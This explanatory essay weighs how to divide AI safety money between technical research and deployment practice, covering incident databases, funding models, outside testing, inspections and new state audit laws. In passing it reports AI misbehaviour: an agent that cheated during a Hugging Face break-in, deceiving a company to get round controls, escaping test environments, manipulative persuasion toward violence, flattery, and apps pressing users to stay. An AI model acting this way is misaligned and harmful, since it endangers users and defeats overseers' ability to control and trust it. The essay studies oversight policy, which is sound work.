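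Research is a public good only if researchers publish it. Strauss and colleagues point out that when each company develops safeguards separately and privately, the others learn little from them. Donors can require grant recipients to publish, which is a good reason to fund independent researchers, but this reason doesn't apply to the much larger research budgets inside companies.

Knowledge about deployment can be a public good too. The University of Nottingham has a British government grant to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. Any company could use the results, just as any company could use a new monitor. A published audit of how apps respond when users say goodbye may also influence designers at several companies. The public-good argument therefore favours shared knowledge over improvements to a single company's product, and both technical research and research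 on how to run AI systems safely produce a lot of shared knowledge.

### Research that has to start early

Paul Christiano began working on human feedback at OpenAI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT made the method famous. Deployment practice can improve much faster, as it did at Anthropic within a few months of engineers moving to security work. If an organisation can buy good monitoring in three months but needs five years to invent a training method, it makes sense to start with the method.

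Critch also argues for starting early because lawmakers seldom require what looks impossible, and a company can more easily claim that a safeguard is impossible if the research it needs will take ten years instead of one. Researchers who publish a working method make that claim harder to defend, and Critch considers this the most important thing a computer scientist can do to prevent an existential disaster. A legal duty to detect scheming agents, for example, would achieve little without a monitor that can detect them. On this view, technical research helps bring about better market behaviour and does not compete with it.

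However, feasibility is often not the obstacle. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for sycophancy before its release and didn't. Some practical work can also take years, such as passing a law, staffing an inspectorate or training people to investigate incidents. Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more to organisations now than in two years because they need time to hire and plan, and this applies to new auditing firms as much as to new laboratories.

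The lead-time argument also depends on how soon AI powerful enough to transform society arrives. Coefficient thinks this may happen within the next few years. If so, a ten-year research programme will finish too late unless AI greatly speeds it up, and access controls and incident procedures become a better choice, because they will be ready in time. As a hedge, most of Coefficient's AI teams plan for a range of dates, while a separate team, set up last year, works only on what to do if time is short.

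### How hard alignment is

An essay that started an exchange on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, argued that AI safety is a never-ending institutional struggle, not a technical problem that somebody will eventually solve. It compared AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have solved almost all of the equivalent of alignment. Reactors and bombs reliably do what they were designed to do, yet the world is still in danger of nuclear war.

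By the same reasoning, aligned AI would ensure safety only if no catastrophe arose from the combined effects of many systems and the people in control were reliably benevolent and responsible. The essayist doubted both. The history of wars and engineering disasters suggested to the essayist that a catastrophe was very unlikely to begin with people who were following the best safety practices of their time. The essayist therefore wanted the field to prioritize government capacity, transparency and disaster preparation.

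One alignment researcher replied that alignment is necessary, though hardly anyone in the field thinks it is sufficient. Without it, people would eventually have a profitable recipe for making powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die. Humanity would have to either never build superintelligent AI, or both invent adequate safety practices and get everyone to follow them. The researcher compared this to virology, where inventing better precautions is worthwhile even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate ones. Some people should make the precautions cheap and easy to use while others campaign for laboratories to adopt them.

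The essayist agreed that such methods should exist, but thought it more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment. The researcher expected future AI to differ from today's in ways that would make alignment much harder. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether today's methods will continue to work on far more capable systems. If they will, further alignment research adds little, and most of the remaining danger comes from people and institutions. If they won't, an inspectorate will have no working solution to make companies use.

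Another participant went further and expected advanced AI to overcome most of today's institutional problems, because smarter systems would coordinate better. The institutional struggle would then last a few decades at most, leaving the largely technical question of whether humanity's successors shared its preferences. The essayist thought ordinary institutions were unlikely to lose control in this way, and worried that people could use the belief to justify harmful acts.

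The incidents of 2026 count against the view that alignment is already good enough, because Anthropic's audits had missed how recklessly its models could behave. But the essayist was right about best practices, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had not taken basic precautions.

A donor who accepts both lessons still has to divide a budget. The alignment researcher said the two kinds of work were obviously not zero-sum. That is true of their benefits, but money granted to one can't also go to the other. To put alignment first, the donor has to believe that current methods will fail, that research can improve them in time, and that companies will use the results. The exchange contains good reasons for the first belief but few for the other two.

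### Staff time and the supply of proposals

Even a donor with a firm view of the right balance may not find enough good projects to support. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, said shortly before the foundation's 2025 call for proposals that a staff shortage had limited its technical grants. His team was also surprised by "how few excellent, shovel-ready" projects it found when it looked for what it was missing. *A Call for AI Safety Research* then offered roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough.

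Proposals were scarce partly because too few people were looking for them. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) reports that the technical team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, from $40 million in 2024 to an expected total of over $140 million in 2025, without any apparent fall in the good done per dollar. The team still had only three grant investigators. Mendel, one of the three, spent most of his time encouraging better proposals. One researcher asked him for $10,000 of computing time and, after several conversations, received $1 million for a more ambitious project, which became a company that uses mathematical proof to check software. However, the judgement that quality held up is the funder's own, and it appeared in a recruiting post.

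Staff time was still scarce in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by Coefficient's Luke Muehlhauser, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Some readers doubted that grantmakers were the real limit, and one named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations could spend more money usefully but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and that others were waiting for staff to review them.

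The shortage also affects practical work. Muehlhauser listed projects that Coefficient wanted someone to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and better monitoring of models' written reasoning. Many critical gaps had attracted no good applications. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes a similar search by Coefficient's governance and policy team. The lack of ready projects is therefore not a reason to avoid deployment practice in particular, but it also doesn't show that money alone would produce more of it.

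Two British government programmes allow a rough comparison. One funded research on systemic safety, meaning the safety of AI in use across society, and the other funded alignment research. The figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| Programme | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded |
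|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety | Over 300 | 82 (about 27%) | 20 (about 7%) |
| Alignment | Over 800 | 101 (about 13%) | 60 (about 7%) |

The systemic programme shortlisted about twice the share of applications that the Alignment Project did, and 62 of its shortlisted projects went unfunded, compared with 41 in alignment. Funding all 62 at the maximum grant of £200,000 would have cost £12.4 million, less than half of the Alignment Project's £27 million. However, the two programmes used different shortlisting procedures, and being shortlisted by either doesn't make a proposal excellent. Some of the systemic projects are also fairly theoretical, such as one on how AI should make hard choices. Others are much closer to deployment practice, including one on overseeing language models in clinics and another on AI in high-hazard industries, so researchers evidently do want to study AI in use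 when funding is available.

A funder's hiring partly determines the supply of proposals. One of Mendel's colleagues thought that without Mendel's knowledge of interpretability and theory, Coefficient would have made fewer and worse grants in those fields. A specialist in hospital procedures or companion apps might similarly lead to more and better grants in deployment practice or product design. But Coefficient's current call for new organisations is limited to catastrophic risks, so the funder has little reason to hire an expert on companion apps and will probably continue to see few good proposals about them.

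## How to judge whether a safety budget is balanced

The critics' fourth premise is that additional money would do more good in product design, deployment practice or market behaviour than in technical research. They usually support this by showing that practical work gets a small share of grants, papers or tests, which is evidence of neglect only if there is a reason to expect a larger share. A household that spends 30 per cent of its income on rent and 0.1 per cent on smoke alarms isn't neglecting fire safety, because a few alarms are enough.

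A funder could call a budget balanced when every kind of work gets an equal share, when each share matches the harm that the work addresses, or when the last dollar spent on each kind of work does the same amount of good.

An equal split between kinds of safety work is easy to check, but each share depends on how many kinds are listed. With four kinds, deployment practice would get 25 per cent. If it were then divided into monitoring and incident response, together they would get 40 per cent, although the dangers hadn't changed. The kinds of work also differ in cost. A training experiment may occupy thousands of chips, while checking that a test network is offline takes an engineer an hour.

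### Matching money to harm

Many critics seem to have harm matching in mind when they compare the causes of incidents with the topics of research. One can express this comparison as a ratio, a type of harm's share of research money divided by its share of total harm. A type that gets 5 per cent of the money and accounts for 20 per cent of the harm has a ratio of 0.25. A ratio of 1 is an exact match, and a lower one suggests neglect.

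The two shares have to cover the same field. According to *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa*, pneumonia and diarrhoea account for 38 per cent of the disease burden in the world's children but get an estimated 0.2 per cent of research funding. The ratio of these shares, about 0.005, probably exaggerates the neglect, because the 0.2 per cent appears to be a share of all health research, including research on adults, while the 38 per cent covers only children. The four per cent that Strauss and colleagues found is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, so dividing it by a share of AI safety incidents would be the same mistake.

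### What incident databases can and cannot supply

For AI, the harm share usually comes from public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. These are good evidence that a kind of harm happens, and often describe how, but they are poor evidence of how common it is, because a harm appears there only if people notice it, recognise that AI caused it and report it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes these steps as a funnel in which the biases multiply. Suppose each step lets through half of shocking chatbot replies but only a tenth of unfair credit decisions. One in eight of the replies would then reach the database, compared with one in a thousand of the credit decisions.

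News coverage causes much of the bias. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit a very small fraction of the incidents that the media report, almost all from English-language outlets, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). In AIAAIC, 46.9 per cent of incidents were in the United States and 5.9 per cent in China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Counts also rise when the public pays more attention to AI, and may fall as AI becomes too ordinary to be news. Companies' own figures have a different bias, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) attributes to investment in detection, since companies that search their records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

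Some of these gaps make the critics' case look weaker than it may be. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they seldom include harm that builds up gradually, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says it probably undercounts dependency and subtle persuasion for this reason. These are the harms that critics most often blame on product design, so product design's true share of harm could be higher than the databases suggest.

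A simple count also treats a rude reply and a death as equal. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but the information is often missing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 incidents to companies' financial filings but couldn't determine whether an incident that a company left out had cost it nothing or had a cost it didn't disclose. Somebody also has to decide what caused each incident. The study of children's incidents recorded one main failure for each, but the break-in at Hugging Face required both a model that cheated and an operator that missed the warnings, so assigning it to only one of them changes the share of incidents attributed to each cause.

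The most serious gap in incident databases is that they can't include disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose there are 100 equally bad incidents a year, product design and deployment practice cause 60 of them, and work on these gets 15 per cent of the money. The ratio of its share of funding to its share of harm is 0.25. If there is also a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster as bad as 10,000 incidents, and the model would be to blame, the expected harm doubles. Design and deployment then account for only 30 per cent of the harm, and the ratio rises to 0.5. At a 10 per cent chance the ratio is 2.75, and the same work looks overfunded. If poor operating practice would cause the disaster instead, even the 1 per cent chance lowers the ratio to 0.19. Two people who agree about every recorded incident can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether this work is neglected, depending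 on how likely they think a disaster is.

### Disease burden and American research funds

Medical researchers have compared funding with harm for decades, using much better data. In 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared spending on 29 diseases by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, with several measures of the harm each disease did. Funding was unrelated to the number of people who had a disease and only weakly related to the number of deaths. The best predictor was disability-adjusted life-years, which combine years lost to early death with an allowance for years lived in poor health. Even this measure explained only 39 per cent of the variation in funding, according to *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011).

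All three researchers later took part in a follow-up. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, compared funding and burden for 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. Dividing each disease's share of NIH money by its share of the American disease burden gives these ratios for 2019, calculated before rounding the shares:

| Disease | Share of NIH funds | Share of disease burden | Ratio |
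|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 7.7% | 0.4% | 21 |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | 6.1% | 1.8% | 3.3 |
| Breast cancer | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.4 |
| Drug use disorders | 4.1% | 5.5% | 0.7 |
| Lung cancer | 1.1% | 3.8% | 0.3 |
| Stroke | 0.9% | 3.4% | 0.3 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.06 |

The extreme ratios may be justified. HIV's ratio was about 16 in 2008 and rose to 21 even though its funding fell by 19 per cent after inflation, because its share of the burden fell faster. Better treatment makes a disease look over-funded, and neglecting the disease might bring the burden back. HIV also does most of its damage outside the United States, which a measure of American burden leaves out. Both problems would affect AI. If filters stop most attempts to get help with weapons, the recorded harm will be low, but that's no reason to stop paying for filters.

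Disease burden explained 29 per cent of the variation in 2019 NIH funding, while each disease's 2008 funding explained 88 per cent. Changes in burden hardly affected changes in funding. The NIH often justifies its choices by scientific opportunity, but Ballreich and colleagues doubted that the same diseases would remain the most promising to study for so long. They suggested that researchers who have built careers on a disease help to keep its budget stable. This gives AI safety's critics some support, since a field can divide its money more by habit than by judgement.

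Other researchers have reached different results with similar data. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, found that burden explained less than 3 per cent of the variation across 27 diseases. *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* reports a strong relationship between funding and both deaths and hospital stays across 107 diseases. The choice of diseases and measures evidently matters a lot. A ratio based on press reports about AI deserves much less confidence than any of these results.

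### New treatments or fuller use of old ones

Research on child deaths offers a closer parallel to the choice between technical research and deployment practice. In *Current Priorities in Health Research Funding and Lack of Impact*, Leroy, Habicht and colleagues (2007) separated research on better medical technology from research on how to deliver technology and get people to use it, and estimated how many deaths each could prevent. They found that 97 per cent of the NIH and Gates Foundation research grants they examined were for new technologies. These technologies could reduce child deaths by 22 per cent, about a third of the reduction possible if existing technologies were fully used.

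This is probably the best precedent for the critics' argument. If effective treatments exist but don't reach the children who need them, inventing more is an odd priority. In five later exercises for the World Health Organization, experts scored competing research proposals on the five main causes of child death. In all five, they also largely favoured research on health policy and health systems, according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*.

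But the 22 per cent and the figure three times as large are both estimates of total benefit that leave out cost. Getting existing treatments to every child would require clinics, roads and nurses in dozens of countries, so the larger benefit could still cost more per life saved. The 97 per cent is also a share of research grants only. Health ministries and families pay for most treatment, much as AI companies pay for most deployment practice. The World Health Organization's experts were also working to a deadline. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* ranked research on delivery highly because it could save lives by that date, not because it had the most long-term potential.

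Child health is also unlike AI safety in several ways. Doctors already knew that vaccines and rehydration salts worked. Some AI safeguards are equally well understood, such as running a hacking test without internet access, but nobody has a proven way to stop a capable agent from behaving recklessly while it does useful work on the internet. Existing safeguards also often go unused for reasons other than a lack of money. A donor can pay a nurse to vaccinate children in a village that wants the vaccine, but can't pay a company to let users leave its companion app if the company profits when they stay. Finally, a vaccine that worked last year will usually work this year, whereas a monitor built for one model may fail on the next.

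### The value of the next unit

Judging balance by equal marginal value avoids many of these problems because the funder compares what the next unit of money would achieve in each area. Suppose a funder has 100 units of money to divide between technical work and deployment practice. Suppose also that the benefit is 3 ln(T) + ln(D), where T is everyone's total spending on technical work, D is everyone's total useful spending on deployment practice, and ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling T always adds the same benefit, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200, and it adds three times as much as doubling D.

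With this formula, the next unit of technical spending is worth 3/T and the next unit of deployment spending 1/D. The funder should put money where the value is higher until the two are equal, which happens when T is three times D.

Suppose a funder has 100 to spend, and the best split of all funding is three to one in favor of technical work. If others already spend 50 on each, the total will be 200 and should be split 150 to 50, so the funder should give all 100 to technical work and nothing to deployment practice. If others' useful deployment spending is only 10, the total will be 160 and should be split 120 to 40, so the funder should give 70 to technical work and 30 to deployment practice.

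The formula assumes that good technical work can partly make up for poor deployment practice. If safety is instead only as good as the weaker of the two, the funder should make T and D equal. The 70 to 30 split then becomes 30 to 70, even though existing spending is the same.

| Others' useful spending (technical, deployment) | How benefits combine | Funder gives to technical work | Funder gives to deployment |
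|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 3 ln(T) + ln(D) | 100 | 0 |
| 50, 10 | 3 ln(T) + ln(D) | 70 | 30 |
| 50, 50 | Smaller of T and D | 50 | 50 |
| 50, 10 | Smaller of T and D | 30 | 70 |

There is some reason to model returns as logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt, who has written a series on prioritising research, argues that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent. If a problem is as likely to need 10 to 20 units of work as 20 to 40, each of those doublings adds the same chance of solving it. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* quotes Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, saying it thinks of returns to its grants as "logarithmic by default".

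The same post mentions that Open Philanthropy assumed returns fall more slowly for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. In that model, the value of the next unit is proportional to 1 divided by spending to the power of 0.375, while the logarithmic formula uses a power of 1. If the example uses 0.375 and still weights technical work three times as heavily, all 100 goes to technical work even when others' useful deployment spending is only 10. Changing an assumption that nobody has measured can therefore remove deployment practice from the budget altogether.

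However, a somewhat wrong split often still achieves most of the possible gain. Suppose others spend 50 on technical work and 10 on deployment practice. If the logarithmic formula holds, dividing the 100 equally achieves 96 per cent of the best possible gain, and giving it all to technical work achieves 82 per cent. If the weaker kind of work sets the limit, an equal split achieves 71 per cent, and giving everything to technical work achieves nothing. Equal shares are a poor test of whether either kind of work is neglected, but they are a reasonable starting point for a funder who doesn't know how the two kinds combine.

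### Published models of safety spending

No published model appears to divide a budget between technical research and deployment practice. The closest is Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, from 2022. In their model, a single funder builds up a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence over AI developers, I, which includes personal connections and policy. The funder wants both to be as useful as possible when human-level AI arrives. They combine into a level of preparedness:

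S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the best split of a fixed total is the same as with logarithms, and when ρ is very negative, preparedness depends on whichever stock is scarcer. Both versions of the worked example are therefore special cases of this formula.

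Cook and Corlouer set the substitution parameter at ρ = 0.3 because they thought AI safety was mainly a technical problem, but one that couldn't be solved in practice without influencing developers. Research and influence each got about half of the spending in all nine scenarios, which varied how hard it is to make AI safe and when AI arrives. When research and influence were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper under their inputs. When they were very poor substitutes, the funder had to spend quickly on influence because there was so little of it.

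The even split reflects guessed inputs more than evidence about AI. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". One early reader thought its errors were large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. The model also assumes that AI companies don't respond to the funder, but they might spend less of their own money on deployment practice if a funder pays for it. Influence is also closer to work on market behaviour than to running systems safely.

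To set their starting point, Cook and Corlouer also roughly classified the $243.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given for AI risk since 2015. They put $132 million under research and $111 million, or about 46 per cent of the total, under influence.

A more recent model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), divides an AI company's computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers, starting from shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent. It compares taking computing power for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers, and using more of it early, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. These probabilities are judgements fed into the model, not estimates from data.

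Gan's model has no separate category for deployment practice, so extra computing power can reduce danger only through safety research. But it does separate the risk of training a stronger AI system from the risk that accumulates each month while a system is in use. Monitoring and access rights would mainly reduce the monthly risk. A version of the model that let companies pay for these measures directly could test the critics' claim, but it would need an estimate of how much risk a given amount of monitoring removes, which nobody has.

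Economists have also modelled how large the whole budget should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year is justified in most of the cases considered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the justified amount at 10 per cent of consumption or more, even for someone who thinks disaster is unlikely. Both amounts are far larger than current spending, but neither model covers how to divide the money.

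In information security, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under fairly broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of an expected loss on preventing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to controls on AI agents and recommends spending where it reduces harm most, rather than on elaborate reviews of trivial actions. If a company expects to lose $1 million a year because of its agents, its limit is about $370,000. If the agents are also expected to cause $9 million of harm to people outside the company, the limit for society as a whole is about $3.7 million, ten times the company's own limit.

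### The facts that decide the split

The worked example depends on how much useful deployment work others already pay for, which AI companies rarely disclose. Even a funder with a payroll figure would have to exclude work that protects only the company, and this exclusion alone could account for the change from 50 to 10 in the example.

A funder also needs to know how the two kinds of work combine, which seems to vary with the harm. In the hacking tests of 2026, either a better-behaved model or a sealed network would have prevented most of the damage. If an agent attempts something harmful in 10 per cent of runs and its surroundings let 10 per cent of attempts through, 1 per cent of runs cause harm, and halving either figure halves the harm. The money should then go towards whichever figure is cheaper to halve. In those tests, securing the network was almost certainly the cheaper option.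 Flattery in chatbots is different, because a test for it and a manager willing to act on the result are of little use without each other, so the weaker of the two limits how much the harm can be reduced.

How quickly returns fall also matters, and so does how companies respond to outside money. Suppose that in the logarithmic example, with others spending 50 and 10, companies withdrew one unit of useful deployment spending for every four the funder gave to deployment. The funder's best split would move only from 70 and 30 to 72.5 and 27.5. A company that refuses to use what the money buys is a bigger problem for the funder.

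None of these facts is known well enough to support the fourth premise for AI safety spending as a whole. The premise can be fairly easy to judge for particular pieces of work. It is hard to think of alignment research that would have done as much about Anthropic's four incidents as a cheap check that the test networks were offline. That comparison holds for the first such check but not for a $100 million budget, which would soon run out of improvements that cheap.

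## Ways of paying for safety in deployment

A budget of $100 million for deployment practice would have to pay for much more than checks on test networks. Several ways of spending such money have at least been proposed, though few have produced results yet. In most of them, a donor, a government or an AI company pays outsiders to examine how AI systems behave or how companies run them.

| What the money buys | Who pays | Sum | Progress so far |
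|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' access to telemetry | AI companies | No estimate | Proposal only |
| Tests that regulators can use | A charitable fund | About $0.8m | Three grants in early 2026 |
| Inspections between AI companies | Donors | $5m to $20m | Prize open, no deadline |
| Yearly audits under Illinois law | Large AI developers | Whatever auditors charge | Begin in 2028 |
| California's register of AI auditors | The state and registered auditors | $5m to $10m a year (2025 estimate) | Due by 2029 |
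| British research on AI in use | The UK government | At most £4m | 20 projects under way |
| Safety staff in organisations that use AI | Employers | No total | Patchy |

### Access to records of deployed systems

Strauss and colleagues propose that companies running high-risk applications give outside researchers three feeds of telemetry through a secure connection. Event logs would record what happened in use, and operation traces would follow each request through the system. A description of each model version would include how the company trained it and its documented limitations. A researcher could then notice, for example, that conversations with a companion app grew much longer after a particular version came out.

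Verified academics would get limited samples, while accredited auditors would see more after signing confidentiality agreements. Regulators could compel companies to hand over records, as with a subpoena. Strauss and colleagues expect this to cost companies little because their monitoring tools already store such records in similar formats.

MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which outsiders tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite under technical privacy protections. By Nvidia's figures, the protections added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost. The expensive part was the staff time spent on legal agreements and code review. The partners published their method but no test scores. Google's own services verified the record of what software had run, so outsiders still had to trust Google to some extent. Telemetry would be harder to share, because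 it includes the conversations of people who never agreed to take part in research.

Strauss and colleagues want to protect those people with differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where the company chooses ε. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and a standard way to protect a count of users adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. That noise would barely affect a count of 20,000 users with some habit, but it would hide a count of 12 users who had mentioned suicide after a particular update.

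The method also works much better for counts than for text. To find out whether a companion app slowly makes someone dependent, a researcher may have to read months of that person's conversations. Users could volunteer their histories, but those who did might not resemble the people most at risk.

Companies also fear that shared records would help people sue them. Strauss and colleagues propose giving them legal protection, and compare this to the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file about possibly illicit transactions. The law shields banks from civil liability for reporting in good faith. The bank system is a good model for reporting to a regulator but a poor one for research, because banks send the reports to a government office and may not disclose that a report exists.

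The protection also has to be narrow, so that people can't sue a company for sharing records but an injured user can still sue over the product. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have gone much further by giving civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Such immunity could easily do more harm than the certificates did good, because lawsuits are one of the few pressures on companies whose customers like a harmful product. Legislators removed the immunity before the bill passed.

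Even a generous scheme would miss some uses of AI. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without exposing users, covers people who use the company's app but not businesses that build on its models. A company's usage data would also exclude people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Testing by outsiders

Testers can find some faults without any records, by opening an account and trying to make the product misbehave. But this may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close the account or sue. A safe harbour is a promise, from the company or in law, not to punish research done in good faith. It might require testers to report faults privately before publishing them and to leave other people's data alone.

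Such a promise costs a company very little. But somebody has to decide who is acting in good faith, and an attacker's requests can look just like a researcher's. If the company decides, it can exclude its critics. A university or another neutral body could vet testers instead, and a donor could pay for that.

Outside testing can change a product that is already in use. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked directly for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives this account to explain why Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000, so the charity had a reason to choose an example of success.

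That grant pays for manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office, which was due in August 2026 to gain powers to enforce rules on the most advanced models. Founders Pledge gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for similar tests before the same deadline, and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard that makes test results comparable. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, has adopted the coalition's data format. The grants are small and regulators can use the work immediately, but a public authority then relies on donors for the tests it needs.

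### Inspectors inside AI companies

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's inspection prize is meant to bring in people who could spot mistakes such as Anthropic's open test networks. According to Manifund, it will go to whoever initiates "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at dangers such as leaks and agents escaping from test environments. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He will add up to $5 million more if other donors give twice what he adds, which could bring the total to $20 million. The prize has no deadline, and the fund will also consider grants for preparing an inspection.

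Engineers from a rival company can make good inspectors because they know where to look and have no reason to flatter the company they inspect. But two companies might agree to go easy on each other, and each could learn the other's secrets, so it makes sense to have an independent supervisor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how capable rivals are can lead teams to take more risks, so inspections would do better to cover locks, networks and monitoring than the abilities of unreleased models.

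The prize's main weakness is that it is too small. OpenAI's search of its old records costs $20 million, the value of the whole prize, every 40 days. The money is unlikely to persuade a company that has something to hide, though it might help employees who already want an inspection to organise one. A prize also rewards only the first inspection. Health donors have dealt with a similar problem by promising in advance to buy a vaccine in bulk if someone develops it. Donors to AI safety could promise a fixed payment for each sound inspection over several years.

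In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. These evaluators may well spot an open network connection sooner than someone who visits once a year. But because the commitment is voluntary, the company can end the arrangement, and it decides what the evaluators may see and publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

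### Laws on audits

An audit, unlike a test of a model, examines how a company works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices. Illinois is the first American state to require something similar. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

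The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models. From 2028, it must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework and the Act's other disclosure rules. The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may require the auditor to read the material on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

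The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares these audits to those under the EU's Digital Services Act and describes a shift from documenting safety processes to showing that they work. An auditor under the Illinois law could, for instance, find out whether on-call engineers really had the power to stop a test.

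However, the audit mainly compares the company with its own framework, so a company that promises little has less to comply with. The law also focuses on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not cover a chatbot that flatters users or begs them to stay.

Even the Hugging Face break-in might not have counted as a reportable incident. It caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would have had to report it only if a model had deceived the company to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met those conditions.

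Penalties are also low. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while OpenAI's search of old records costs $3 million every six days. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Companies may fear bad publicity from a critical report more than the fine. The state will also charge them for the cost of administering the Act.

California took a different approach in September 2026, with two laws that regulate auditors but don't require any company to hire one. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". These would assess the risks of AI systems in operation, which could include companion apps as well as powerful models. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the scheme as voluntary. One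 reason for a company to take part is that a court can consider the audit in a later lawsuit over harm, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell audits that the law covers, and members of the public can report misconduct. An earlier version would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Auditors' fees will help fund the final scheme. If few companies volunteer for audits, registered auditors will have little work.

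### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois and California both let the audited company pay its auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Illinois also forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent open bribery, but the company still chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five leading AI developers, so an auditor that upsets one of them may lose a fifth of the market.

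Job offers from audited companies are another temptation for auditors. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred them from working for such a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who hopes to join the company can therefore finish the report and then apply.

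Paid auditors can probably be trusted on simple facts, such as whether a test network is offline, because a later inspector could easily expose a false answer. They deserve less trust on questions of judgement, such as whether a company has enough people watching its agents. Their findings also depend on what the company lets them examine. OpenAI, for example, kept its handling of the July break-in out of METR and Redwood's investigation. Illinois's rule on access to material should help, but it doesn't change who picks the auditor.

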